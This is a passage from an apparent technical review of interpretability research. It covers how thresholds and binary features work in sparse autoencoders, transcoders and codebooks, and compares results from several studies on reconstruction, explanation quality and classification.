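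An ordinary ReLU autoencoder can remove weak false activations by lowering the bias, but this also shrinks the strong activations. A separate threshold removes the weak ones without shrinking the strong ones. A binary feature is only on or off, with no strength to preserve, so the bias alone is enough.

The training loss adds a penalty $\lambda$ for each active feature to the reconstruction error:

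$$L = \|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i H_{\theta_i}(\pi_i),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the pre-activation of feature $i$. On a single input, a small change in $\theta_i$ almost never changes this loss. Averaged over inputs, however, raising $\theta_i$ by a small amount $\delta$ switches the feature off on a share $p_i(\theta_i)\,\delta$ of them, where $p_i$ is the density of the pre-activations. Each of these inputs saves a penalty of $\lambda$ but gets a worse reconstruction. The derivative of the average loss is

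$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial\theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i\, d_i\cdot(x-\hat x).$$

(Here the step takes the value one half exactly at the threshold.)

Almost no pre-activation in a batch equals $\theta_i$ exactly, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues use those nearby. They replace the missing derivatives with

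$$\frac{\partial H_\theta(z)}{\partial\theta} := -\frac1\varepsilon K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z)}{\partial\theta} := -\frac\theta\varepsilon K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The kernel $K$ is a function with area 1 centred on zero. They use a rectangle, which equals 1 between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ and 0 elsewhere, so only pre-activations within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold contribute. Backpropagation over a batch of $N$ inputs then gives

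$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(I_i(x_n)-\lambda\big)\,K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i(x_n)-\theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

which is a standard statistical estimate of the true derivative above. The coarse gradients of the previous section generally have no such justification.

Narrowing the window makes the estimate less biased but noisier. Rajamanoharan and colleagues scaled the activations to a mean squared length of 1 and set both $\varepsilon$ and the initial thresholds to 0.001. If the density at the threshold were 1, about four of the 4,096 tokens in each of their batches would fall inside the window. Other kernel shapes gave similar results.

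For an isolated feature with a direction of length 1, switching off a firing of strength $\theta$ adds $\theta^2$ to the error. The threshold therefore settles where $\theta^2 = \lambda$, and without a penalty it falls to zero. For a binary feature with levels 0 and $r$, the same comparison gives

$$\theta^2 - (\theta-r)^2 = \lambda \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta = \frac r2 + \frac{\lambda}{2r}.$$

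The midpoint rule is the special case $\lambda = 0$. With the exponential strengths from the example, the best binary threshold is $\sqrt{1+\lambda}$, compared with $\sqrt\lambda$ for JumpReLU. Thresholds copied from a trained JumpReLU autoencoder would therefore keep many weak firings that a binary reconstruction should leave out.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues' training method only partly carries over to binary features. They use a substitute derivative only for the threshold, while the encoder's weights learn from the gradient through activations above it. Binary outputs are constant above the threshold, so that gradient is zero and the encoder would need a straight-through gradient of its own.

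JumpReLU autoencoders with 131,000 features, tested on Google's language model Gemma 2 9B, damaged the model's predictions no more than TopK autoencoders with the same average number of active features, and sometimes slightly less. Human raters found the two types' features about equally interpretable. One version of the JumpReLU loss penalises deviations from a target number of active features. This controls the average number across inputs, whereas TopK fixes the number for each input.

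### Rare and common features need different cuts

The best threshold for reconstruction may not be the best for explanation. In a toy example with 100,000 tokens, one feature detects a common property that occurs on 10,000 tokens, and another detects a rare property that occurs on 100. Each feature activates on every token that has its property, with strengths that follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. It also activates by mistake on 2% of the other tokens, with exponentially distributed strengths of mean 0.25.

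Precision is the share of the feature's firings where the property is present, and recall is the share of tokens with the property where the feature fires. Here, a threshold of 0 counts every positive activation as a firing.

| Cut | Recall, both | Precision, common | Precision, rare | $F_1$, common | $F_1$, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% | 5% | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 96% | 18% | 0.74 | 0.28 |
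| 1 | 37% | 99% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 14% | 100% | 95% | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 removes 63% of each feature's correct firings. The common feature gains little precision, but the rare feature's precision rises from 5% to 50%. The threshold that maximizes $F_1$ is 0 for the common feature and about 1 for the rare one.

If the binary feature has to reproduce activation strengths, including those of mistaken activations, the common feature gets the higher threshold instead. The midpoint rule sets the threshold at about 1 for the common feature and 0.34 for the rare one, whose activations are mostly weak mistakes that pull down the upper level. At 0.34, only 12% of the rare feature's firings are correct, so an explanation such as "fires on Arabic script" would be badly wrong, even though no other threshold would give a better two-level reconstruction.

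Labels help only if the criterion takes rarity into account. Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), in *ActivationReasoning*, use features of sparse autoencoders as propositions in logical rules, for example to infer the Golden Gate Bridge from "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA". For each concept they choose the threshold that maximises balanced accuracy,

$$\tfrac12\big(\text{share of present cases above the cut} + \text{share of absent cases below it}\big).$$

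Each share is calculated within its own group, so the concept's frequency doesn't affect the criterion. In the toy example, this criterion would set both thresholds at 0 and leave the rare feature with a precision of 5%. Helff and colleagues also default to a threshold of 0 when they have no labels. They soften the effect by passing on how far the activation exceeds the threshold, so a weak activation counts as weak evidence instead of getting the full weight that a strict presence indicator would give it.

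Benchmarks also need a threshold. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests autoencoders on artificial data with known features, counts a learned feature as firing whenever its activation is above 0. A feature that is reliable only at high activations therefore gets low precision, even if a higher threshold would have made it a good detector.

### How explanations change with the cut

If a unit responded to the same property at every activation strength, moving the threshold would change how often it fires but not which property it indicates. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) tested this on image networks in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. They used a clustering algorithm to sort each unit's nonzero activations into five ranges, then searched for the combination of three concepts, such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", that best overlapped with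 each range.

Many of the labels for weak activations turned out to be uninformative. They were mostly unions of colours, they recurred across units, and the search returned the same kind of label for untrained networks. La Rosa and colleagues call such ranges unspecialised. Their main results for ranges from the weakest to the strongest activations were:

| Range | Mean IoU of the best label | Unspecialised units | Predictions changed by masking the range |
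|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |

IoU is highest where the labels are least informative, so choosing a threshold by IoU alone could favour the wrong range. The last column shows that masking the weakest range changed the fewest predictions, but masking any one of the three middle ranges changed nearly as many as masking the strongest. A high threshold, which makes the binary feature fire only on the strongest activations, therefore omits part of the unit's effect on predictions.

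Labels also changed between the informative ranges. In networks with ReLU, lower activations tended to match general concepts such as buildings or sky, and higher ones matched more specific objects. One unit responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths. When La Rosa and colleagues lowered a single threshold from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%, colour labels became more common and object labels rarer. They also judged about 85% of units to respond to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, compared with 31% in earlier work that looked only at the highest activations. They warn that these judgements are subjective. These results concern ordinary units in image networks, and sparse autoencoder features may be more consistent.

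High thresholds can also hide errors in an explanation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that fires on dogs and cats but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The images with high activations all show animals, so "animal" fits them as well as "pet" does. We can see the error only if we also include images on which the unit doesn't fire. The share of firings that fit the explanation is the precision from the toy example, but Oikarinen and colleagues call it recall because they treat the explanation as a prediction of the unit's activity.

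Oikarinen and colleagues also compared ways of scoring explanations on units whose function is known, such as the outputs of a classifier. A good score should rank correct explanations above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, correlation with real-valued activations achieved 0.877, while $F_1$ and IoU, the best scores based on binarised activations, achieved 0.814. The binarisation quantile had been tuned on 5% of the units in each setting. They think the binary scores did worse because binarising discards information and because one threshold rarely suits all units.

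In some studies the cut made little difference. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) explains units of an image classifier using images that activate them strongly. It keeps an image only if the ratio of its activation to the unit's median is high enough. As the required ratio varied from 4 to 12, one similarity score stayed between 0.78 and 0.80, with no clear trend. All of these cuts select from the strongest activations, so the experiment doesn't cover the weak ones that La Rosa and colleagues found uninformative.

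*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) counts a neuron in a transformer's MLP layers as on when its activation exceeds 0.1. In one layer, seven neurons fire on 74–99% of the tokens that the layer processes almost linearly and on 15–26% of the most nonlinear cases. An eighth neuron fires on 0.4% of the nearly linear cases and 80.7% of the most nonlinear ones. The paper reports that this pattern holds at five thresholds. Differences this large would probably persist at a different threshold even if the neurons switched between on and off for many individual tokens. This robustness applies to the joint pattern of the eight neurons, not to a verbal explanation of each.

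A higher threshold can also suit the purpose of the analysis. *Human-like Content Analysis for Generative AI with Language-Grounded Sparse Encoders* (2025) uses sparse features to compare images from different generative models. Raising the threshold made the features fire less often but made the models easier to tell apart. A feature can miss many of its cases and still be useful for this comparison, as long as its remaining firings differ between models. A feature meant to record every occurrence of a property needs a lower threshold.

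## Binarising the features of an already trained model

One can replace a trained network's real-valued features with two-valued ones and measure how much the loss rises. If it hardly changes, the features' activation strengths contained little that the task required. If it rises sharply, either the strengths mattered or the two values were badly chosen, so a fair test has to search for good values.

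### A two-level step at every node of a circuit

In their work on weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues ran such a search on 20 small tasks. In each task, the model chooses between two continuations of Python code, such as a single or double quote to close a string. They first pruned the model to a circuit, the smallest set of nodes they could find that kept the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 86% for the right answer. A node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the vector that runs through the network. They held each node outside the circuit at its mean activation.

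Gao and colleagues then put a step function at every node of the circuit. Its two outputs are levels $\ell$ and $r$ that differ from node to node:

$$\psi_0(x) = \ell + (r-\ell)\,H_m(x), \qquad m = \frac{\ell+r}{2},$$

where $H_m$ is the step from 0 to 1 at the midpoint $m$.

Free levels are useful because many nodes don't have a natural zero. One neuron in the string-closing circuit is positive on an opening double quote and negative on an opening single quote. If its outputs were restricted to 0 and 1 and the weights stayed the same, the next layer would no longer receive the sign.

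To find starting levels for a node, they tried cuts at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way between its smallest and largest observed activations. For each cut, they set $\ell$ to the mean of the activations below it and $r$ to the mean of those above, then kept the choice that hurt performance least. The cut is used only to calculate the levels, and the step switches at their midpoint. Suppose a node takes the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 8, 9 and 10. The one-quarter cut, at 2.5, gives levels of 0.25 and 7.5 with a midpoint of 3.875, so the 3 is assigned to the lower level even though it was above the cut.

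The circuit doesn't switch to steps all at once. Gao and colleagues train it with a function $\psi_t$ that equals the identity at $t=1$ and the step at $t=0$, and in between mixes the identity with a sigmoid of temperature $t$. Inputs of exactly $\ell$ and $r$ pass through unchanged at every stage, so a node that already takes only these two values notices nothing. The schedule is

$$t = (1-\text{progress})^5 .$$

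This falls quickly, to 0.59 after a tenth of the training, 0.03 at the halfway point and 0.001 after three quarters, so the circuit's steps are nearly hard for about half its training.

Gao and colleagues name only the two levels per node as parameters in this procedure, and they don't state whether the model's weights also change. If only the levels change, a low final loss shows that the original computation works with two values per node. If the weights change too, the low loss may instead come from a somewhat different computation that the circuit has learned.

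Circuits for many tasks still worked after binarisation. Since pruning had brought every circuit to the same loss, the losses after binarisation are comparable across models, though Gao and colleagues call the results very noisy. With the number of nonzero weights held constant, models with more total parameters tended to binarise better. More nonzero weights at a constant total also helped, even though they made circuits larger, and Gao and colleagues don't explain why. One possibility is that larger circuits can spread a quantity over more nodes, so one bit per node is enough.

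These conditions favour binary nodes because every task has only two possible answers, and the test covers only the prompts of that task, on which a node may take far fewer distinct values than it does in ordinary code. Gao and colleagues relate the test to causal scrubbing, an earlier method which requires that any two values of a node with the same claimed meaning be interchangeable. Even under these favourable conditions, their models meet this requirement on some tasks and fail it on others.

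The nodes that seemed hard to binarise were the channel with three levels for bracket depth and the attention keys that grow along the context. Gao and colleagues report this from inspecting nodes, without a score for each. One step later in the bracket circuit, a second attention head applies a threshold. It compares the depth signal with a learned constant and writes "close two brackets" only when the signal is clearly larger. Its output is already close to binary, so binarising it should do little harm, whereas the depth signal it receives is graded.

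### Classifying texts by which features are present

For text classification, crude presence indicators work about as well as continuous features. The method of summing each feature's activations over a text and cutting the sum at 1 comes from Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They took ready-made JumpReLU autoencoders for three of Google's Gemma 2 models (2B, 9B and the instruction-tuned 9B-IT), with 16,000 to 131,000 features and about 100 of them active per token. For each text, the pipeline

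1. computes the features at every token, at an early, middle or late layer;
2. keeps either all of them or only the 20 or 50 strongest per token;
3. adds up each feature's activations over the tokens;
4. optionally replaces each sum by 1 if it exceeds 1 and by 0 otherwise;
5. passes the resulting vector to a logistic regression, the only part that learns anything.

Gallifant and colleagues describe the bit as showing whether a feature was triggered above zero. This is accurate if the feature's JumpReLU threshold is above 1, because a single firing is then enough to set the bit. Features with lower thresholds may need several weak firings to set it.

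The datasets include toxic comments in several languages, attempts to jailbreak a model, harmful prompts, election questions, and bank customer queries sorted into 77 categories. The baselines are a weighted bag of words and a linear classifier on the model's activations at the last token.

When all features were kept, the binarised version beat both baselines and matched the best result from the versions that kept only the strongest features. The continuous top-50 version was sometimes ahead, by a margin that Gallifant and colleagues call typically small. Binarising after keeping only the top 20 or 50 features could make the results worse. A plausible reason is that a short list has fewer bits to make up for the lost activation strengths, whereas the full set gives the classifier thousands of bits per text, many of them redundant.

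The advantage over ordinary activations is less certain. On toxic comments, Gallifant and colleagues report $F_1$ scores of 0.85–0.90 for binarised features, 0.80–0.85 for the model's activations and 0.75–0.80 for small sets of features chosen by how much their means differ between the classes. But in their table of scores by layer for the same task, the autoencoder features and the model's activations both average 0.769 across 12 combinations of model, layer and translation. They also note that when classifiers trained in one language and tested in another are included, the small sets do better on average than the full set and vary less. So binarising does little harm here, but the case for using the dictionary at all is weaker than it appears from the first set of scores.

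Wider dictionaries lowered the scores in every configuration, and the drop was steepest with continuous features. A useful feature with small activations needs a large weight, which the logistic regression penalises, and a few very strong activations can dominate the sum. Binarising removes both problems by putting all features on the same scale, which may be why it helped more in wide dictionaries.

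Gallifant and colleagues also used binarised features to predict whether Gemma 2 9B-IT would answer a factual question correctly. When the right context passage was provided, the predictions reached an $F_1$ above 0.8. Features from the 2B model predicted correctness nearly as well as the 9B model's own features, and sometimes better.

### Why a label needs less than a reconstruction

Suppose an "insult" feature has strengths of 2, 5 and 9 in three toxic texts and 0 in all harmless ones. A classifier that gets only the bit can give it a weight of 10 and add a bias of −5. It then assigns a 99.3% probability of toxicity to each toxic text and 0.7% to each harmless one. The classifier doesn't need the exact strengths here because every text with a nonzero strength is toxic.

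A decoder has to reproduce the strengths themselves. All three texts produce the same bit, so the decoder can only assign them a single level. The best level is the mean strength, 5.33, which leaves a total squared error of 24.7, or 22% of the sum of the squared strengths. No choice of decoder weights for this feature can reduce that error. Other features could correct part of it, but only if they distinguish the three texts.

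Classification also fails when the label depends on proportions. A French text with one English quotation and an English text with one French quotation activate the same two language features, so their bits are identical. The two texts would be easy to distinguish by their summed activations.

### What finer codes keep

Between one bit and a full real number there are intermediate codes. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a way of sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. For each token, the sender has to state which features are active and how strongly. With $L_0$ active features out of $D$, and $B$ bits for each strength, the message needs at most about

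$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. For an autoencoder on GPT-2 with 65 active features out of 25,000, and with $B = 7$, this comes to 1,405 bits. (Seven bits is an 8-bit number without its sign. It is an assumption in the calculation, and Ayonrinde and colleagues don't measure what that precision costs on GPT-2.) Sending the layer's 768 activations directly at the same precision would take 5,376.

In the formula, 950 of the 1,405 bits identify the active features and the other 455 encode their strengths. For binary features $B$ is 0, so the same number of bits can describe 96 active features instead of 65. By this measure, a binary dictionary of equal width gives a shorter description if it reaches the same error with fewer than 96 active features per token.

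Ayonrinde and colleagues measured the effect of rounding feature strengths after training, using images of handwritten digits. Rounding to about 5 bits per nonzero value changed the squared error by only about 0.0001, against a permitted error of 0.015, so 32 levels were almost as good as real numbers. For evenly spaced levels, removing one bit roughly quadruples the squared rounding error, so rounding to 2 bits would add about 0.006, over 40% of the permitted error. The rule becomes unreliable with so few levels, but it suggests that most of the loss from binarising, which leaves no bits for strength, comes from removing the last few bits.

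*Lngram v2* (Zheng, Wen and colleagues, 2026) learns codes that are binary from the start instead of rounding existing features, so it provides a different kind of evidence, about how much a model's activations can convey through signs alone. It adds a memory to vision-language models that looks up stored vectors by a discrete code. To produce the code, the model multiplies a token's normalised activations by a learned matrix and turns each of the 512 results into a 1 if it is positive and a 0 otherwise. Groups of four bits form 128 symbols, each with 16 possible values. The matrix trains together with the rest of the model, using a substitute gradient that compares the memory entries each bit would fetch as a 0 and as a 1.

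To measure this, Zheng and colleagues tried to recover which concepts occur in 3,000 photographs. For each test token they found the 10 most similar tokens from other images, judged either by the continuous activations or by the number of matching symbols, and predicted the concepts of those neighbours. The score is average precision, which is high when the method ranks cases with the concept above cases without it. The share retained counts only the improvement over a prediction from the token's position and the image's source:

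| Layer | Where the concept occurs | Activations | Codes only | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caption | 0.240 | 0.200 | 82% |
| 1 | Whole image | 0.318 | 0.274 | 84% |
| 1 | Image region | 0.470 | 0.397 | 84% |
| 13 | Caption | 0.207 | 0.153 | 71% |
| 13 | Whole image | 0.286 | 0.222 | 74% |
| 13 | Image region | 0.403 | 0.268 | 66% |

The shares refer to what this simple neighbour search can find, and the activations may contain much more. The losses are larger in the deeper layer.

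Individual symbols are much less informative than the whole code. One symbol value associated with giraffes raises the probability of a giraffe from 2.4% to only 21.7%, and another raises the probability of a person from 53.6% to 63.3%. Of the 14,002 such associations that Zheng and colleagues could check, 9,220 held up on new images. Adding up the separate effects of all symbols retained 32–55% of the improvement, far less than the full code retained. A code can therefore be fully discrete and keep most of the meaning without any single symbol that reliably detects giraffes.

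### What a feature's strength may encode

Two activations of the same feature, 2 and 6, can differ in meaning in at least four ways, and each calls for a different treatment of the threshold:

| Strength as | Example | Consequence for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | How likely it is that the script is Arabic | Depends on the cost of misses and false alarms |
| Intensity | How angry a sentence is | Any cut is possible, but the explanation must name the degree |
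| Count | How many brackets are open | One cut between each pair of neighbouring numbers |
| Position | How late in the text a token comes | A single cut keeps only "early" and "late" |

If strength is confidence, binarising makes the most sense, because the underlying property really is either present or absent. Let the pre-activation $a$ be the log-odds of the property. Reporting it as present costs less on average whenever

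$$a > \log\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}} .$$

If the activation is read as the log-odds that the feature is present, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to −2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 10%. The Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues studied fits the log-odds reading fairly well, since stronger activations were much more likely to come from Arabic text.

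Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, give a theoretical argument for the same reading. They assume that discrete concepts $z_1,\dots,z_n$, such as tense or topic, generate both a text $x$ and its next token. A model trained to predict that token then has a representation

$$f(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(z_1\mid x);\ \dots;\ \log p(z_n\mid x)\big] + b ,$$

where each block lists the log-probabilities of all values of one concept, $A$ is a matrix and $b$ a constant vector. So the real numbers in the network are mixtures of the logarithms of how probable each concept is, given the text. The result needs three conditions. The output vectors of the possible next tokens must be varied enough, the text must almost determine the concepts, and changing the next token must change the probabilities of the concepts only slightly.

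Under this theory, thresholding the exact log-probability at zero, as one would with a sparse autoencoder's features, would mark every concept as absent, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. A threshold of −0.69, the logarithm of 50%, marks the concepts that are more likely than not to be present. Log-probabilities also vary little among concepts that are clearly present, where they are close to 0, and a lot among absent ones, falling from −4.6 at a probability of 1% to −9.2 at 0.01%. In a sparse autoencoder, by contrast, absent features are all exactly 0 and present ones vary. For this reason Liu and colleagues enforce sparsity on the probabilities instead of on their logarithms.

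The argument only partly supports the confidence reading. The theorem's $f(x)$ is the vector that the model combines directly with the output weights, but researchers usually train autoencoders on earlier layers. Liu and colleagues also stress that many different decompositions produce the same representation, so a given autoencoder feature may not correspond to one log-probability.

Intensity has no natural threshold, so choosing one for an anger feature means deciding what counts as angry. If mild annoyance scores 3, a threshold of 4 excludes it, and the binary feature has to be described as "very angry". Recording more than two levels of intensity takes more than one bit.

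Counts have natural gaps, but the averaging in the bracket channel blurs them. In a simplified text of $n$ tokens, one open bracket gives a signal of $1/n$ and two give $2/n$. A fixed cut $\theta$ separates the two cases only if

$$\frac1n < \theta \le \frac2n \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac1\theta < n \le \frac2\theta .$$

A threshold of 0.02 would work for texts of 51 to 100 tokens. In shorter texts, one bracket is enough to exceed it, and in longer texts, two brackets are not enough. The threshold would have to decrease as the text gets longer, which a fixed presence indicator cannot do.

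Feature strengths that encode position are hard to binarise for a different reason. An attention head compares the scores of many tokens, and a key that grows along the context gives each later token a slightly higher score. With a single threshold, all tokens on the same side of it get the same score. Distinguishing the 256 positions in the context of Gao and colleagues' models would take 8 bits, and the weights that read the key would have to change to use them.

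We can test which differences in activation strength matter without knowing what they mean. If we swap activations of 2 and 6 between inputs and the model's answers stay the same, the difference was irrelevant to that task. To tell whether strength represents confidence or intensity, we also need labels, because swapping the values should change the output in either case.

### Detected features as logical propositions

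Logical rules operate on statements that are either true or false, so applying them to continuous features requires a threshold. *ActivationReasoning*, by Helff and colleagues, applies the threshold after combining features into concepts. A concept such as "bridge" can be a single autoencoder feature, a weighted sum of the features whose means differ most between tokens with and without the concept, or a small decision tree. The tree can require one feature, exclude another, and apply different thresholds to different branches. A concept counts as true when its score exceeds its threshold. For example, a margin of 0.9 for "bridge" at token 15 enters the rule engine as just "bridge".

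The engine works by forward chaining. It finds rules whose conditions are all true, adds their conclusions to the list of true statements, and repeats until nothing new follows. Helff and colleagues then add the decoder directions of the inferred concepts to the model's activations, which steers the model's answer towards the conclusion.

They tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of reasoning problems. In PrOntoQA, the model has to prove or disprove a statement from given rules in one, three or five steps. In Rail2Country, which they created, it matches the colours of a train's cars to a country's flag, and in the harder version similes such as "coloured like a tomato" replace the colour words. ProverQA has logic problems in more natural language. The numbers are percentages of correct answers:

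| Problems | Llama | Llama with rules | Gemma | Gemma with rules | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA, one step | 51.0 | 95.0 | 48.5 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| PrOntoQA, five steps | 50.3 | 95.3 | 47.9 | 93.5 | 66.4 |
| Rail2Country, colours named | 41.0 | 74.7 | 35.3 | 93.7 | 82.7 |
| Rail2Country, similes | 29.7 | 62.7 | 25.7 | 86.0 | 69.0 |
| ProverQA, easy | 43.6 | 92.8 | 39.4 | 94.0 | 81.0 |
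| ProverQA, hard | 36.8 | 70.8 | 25.8 | 69.6 | 46.4 |

The comparison somewhat favours the rules. Helff and colleagues encode each problem's rules in the engine, which does the deduction for the language model, while GPT-4o (a model from 2024) has to work out everything from the text. Because the engine applies rules without mistakes, accuracy doesn't fall between one step and five. The remaining errors come from finding the right propositions and turning the conclusion into an answer. The results show that thresholded concepts can be reliable enough for exact rules to work on them.

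The similes show why it helps to combine activation strengths before thresholding. "Coloured like a tomato" weakly activates many features. When Helff and colleagues tested detection separately, the plain autoencoder features recovered none of these implicit colours, while the combined representations recovered most. Binarising each feature first would have discarded the weak activations before they could be combined.

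A fourth test compares the three types of representation on unsafe content in 14 categories from the BeaverTails dataset. The baseline, which takes the feature with the highest activation for each category, reached a balanced accuracy of 57.9%, where 50% is chance. ActivationReasoning reached 73.4% with one feature per concept, 79.2% with several and 83.0% with decision trees. The trees helped most in categories that depend on context, such as terrorism, where accuracy rose from 52.2% with a single feature to 86.0% with a tree. For misinformation about ethics, law and safety, the tree reached only 62.0%. Helff and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any feature that tracks the category well, which a better threshold can't fix.

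## Sparse autoencoders trained with binary features

When the step function is applied during training, the result depends on how much of the network can adapt to it. Some researchers retrain the whole language model to use binary features, while others train only a small dictionary and leave the model unchanged.

### Codebook features

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, put the bits into the language model itself. After an attention head or an MLP block they insert a codebook, a list of typically 10,000 learned vectors called codes. The codebook compares the activation vector $a$ with every code by cosine similarity, takes the set $S$ of the $k$ most similar codes, and passes on their plain sum:

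$$a \;\to\; \sum_{i\in S} c_i .$$

Each code is either in the sum or not, so it acts as a binary feature. The same vector is used for encoding and decoding. Choosing 8 of 10,000 codes transmits 91 bits, whereas a vector of 1,024 activations at 4 bits each can hold 4,096 bits.

Tamkin and colleagues start from a trained model, insert the codebooks in every layer, and fine-tune everything on next-token prediction. A second loss term keeps the codes close to the activations they replace. On Wikipedia articles, a model with 410 million parameters reached a loss of 2.41 without codebooks and 2.74 with eight codes per attention head. The second figure is about the same as the loss of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters (2.72). With 64 codes per head, the loss was 2.55. Codebooks on the MLP outputs gave a loss of 3.03 with 100 codes. Splitting each output vector into 16 parts, each with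 its own codebook and 64 active codes, reduced this to 2.57.

Much of this success depends on letting the model adapt to the codebooks. Tamkin and colleagues trained a four-layer model on an artificial language whose sequences follow the permitted transitions between 100 states. It produced valid transitions 96.8% of the time without codebooks and 96.4% with codebooks on the attention heads. When they froze the model and trained only the codebooks, the figure fell to 58.5% with training on next-token prediction and 43.4% with training only to reconstruct activations. A binary sparse autoencoder also has to reconstruct the activations of a frozen model. Its task is easier in one respect, because it replaces activations at a single layer, so errors can't build up from one codebook to the next. But freezing also hurt a one-layer model trained on children's stories, whose next-token accuracy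 fell from 57.9% to 51.7% with the reconstruction loss alone.

The codes were good detectors of particular states in the artificial language, with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron at the same recall. They also made steering simple, since a code is either on or off and there is no strength to set. Switching on the codes for football in the Wikipedia model raised the share of generated texts that mention football from 7.5% to 95%.

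A few codes fired extremely often and most never fired at all, two side effects that also appeared in later work. In one model of the artificial language, the number of codes in use ranged from 11 to 3,071 out of 10,000, depending on the codebook. Starting with fewer codes reduced accuracy, so the unused codes may have played some role during training.

### A step after TopK

Quirke and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train a dictionary on its activations. Their binary skip-transcoder computes

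$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{Binarise}\big[\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})\big] + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where Binarise turns every positive number into 1 and everything else into 0. The backward pass uses the slope of a sigmoid, as in other straight-through estimators. TopK passes gradients only to the features it keeps, so with $k=32$ at most 32 features learn from any one token.

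Training became more stable when Quirke and colleagues gave the sigmoid a "temperature parameter of 2". They don't write out the formula, and the two possible readings have opposite effects:

| Reading | Slope at 0 | Slope at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No temperature | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| 2 divides the input | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| 2 multiplies the input | 0.5 | 0.005 |

A temperature conventionally divides the sigmoid's input. This reading also fits the reported stability better, because the features that survive TopK tend to have large pre-activations, and a flatter sigmoid still gives them a useful gradient.

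Binarising also changes the role of the decoder. In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, researchers usually fix the length of every decoder direction at 1 and let the activation set the strength. Under this rule, a binary feature would add a vector of length 1 whenever it is active, however large or small the property's usual contribution is. Quirke and colleagues drop the rule for transcoders but don't say whether they also drop it for binary autoencoders. If they kept it, it limited those autoencoders in a way that binary features don't require.

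### GroupMax

Quirke and colleagues found that Gumbel noise with a softmax gradient further improved reconstruction, but could make training unstable when the gradient had to pass through TopK. They don't explain the instability. One likely reason is that an ordinary softmax is the relaxation that matches the Gumbel-max trick, which picks one option from a list, so it isn't the right relaxation for TopK, which picks $k$ options jointly.

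GroupMax replaces TopK. It divides the features into $k$ groups of equal size and keeps the largest pre-activation in each, which is the kind of choice the trick was designed for. For example, take pre-activations of 2.1, 0.9, −0.3 and 0.2 with $k=2$. TopK followed by the binary step gives (1, 1, 0, 0). GroupMax compares the first with the second and the third with the fourth, and gives (1, 0, 0, 1).

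The groups are just consecutive features in the list, so two features in the same group can never be active together, even if their properties often occur together. Training has to put such features in different groups. With 16,384 features and $k=32$, GroupMax's choice of active features can carry at most $32\log_2 512 = 288$ bits when every group has a positive winner, compared with about 330 for TopK with 32 active features. The loss is modest, and GroupMax trained reliably with Gumbel noise.

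When Quirke and colleagues trained binary autoencoders with Adam, the most common optimiser for neural networks, nearly all the features stopped being used. They switched to a version of Signum, which changes each weight by a fixed amount based on the sign of its averaged gradient, but kept Adam for most other dictionaries on the smaller of their two language models. For autoencoders on that model, the comparison between binary and continuous features is therefore also a comparison between optimisers, which makes the results harder to interpret than those for transcoders.

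### Better explanations and a few features that fire everywhere

The main experiments used SmolLM2-135M, a 135-million-parameter language model, with three training runs per dictionary. The model's cross-entropy rose more when a binary dictionary replaced the original component than when a continuous one did. Binary dictionaries also left more variance unexplained. However, their features were easier to explain. On the fuzzing task, in which a judge decides whether highlighted tokens fit an explanation, the unweighted $F_1$ of binary skip-transcoders matched or exceeded that of continuous ones in every layer and at every $k$.

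The advantage disappeared when Quirke and colleagues weighted the scores by firing frequency, and continuous features scored slightly higher overall. In layer 9, one binary feature fired on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous feature fired on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues show examples of a frequently firing binary feature on text about loan applications, diets, cyclones and the US Capitol, with no visible common theme.

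The weighted score is less reliable than it looks because it uses only 100 features from each of four layers. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features, with 32 active per token, and 20 of its features each fire on half of all tokens. These 20 account for 31% of all activations, yet a random sample of 100 features has only a 12% chance of including at least one of them. If the sample includes one, that feature gets roughly 80% of the weight. Otherwise, the score misses these features entirely. Averaging over three runs removes only part of this noise.

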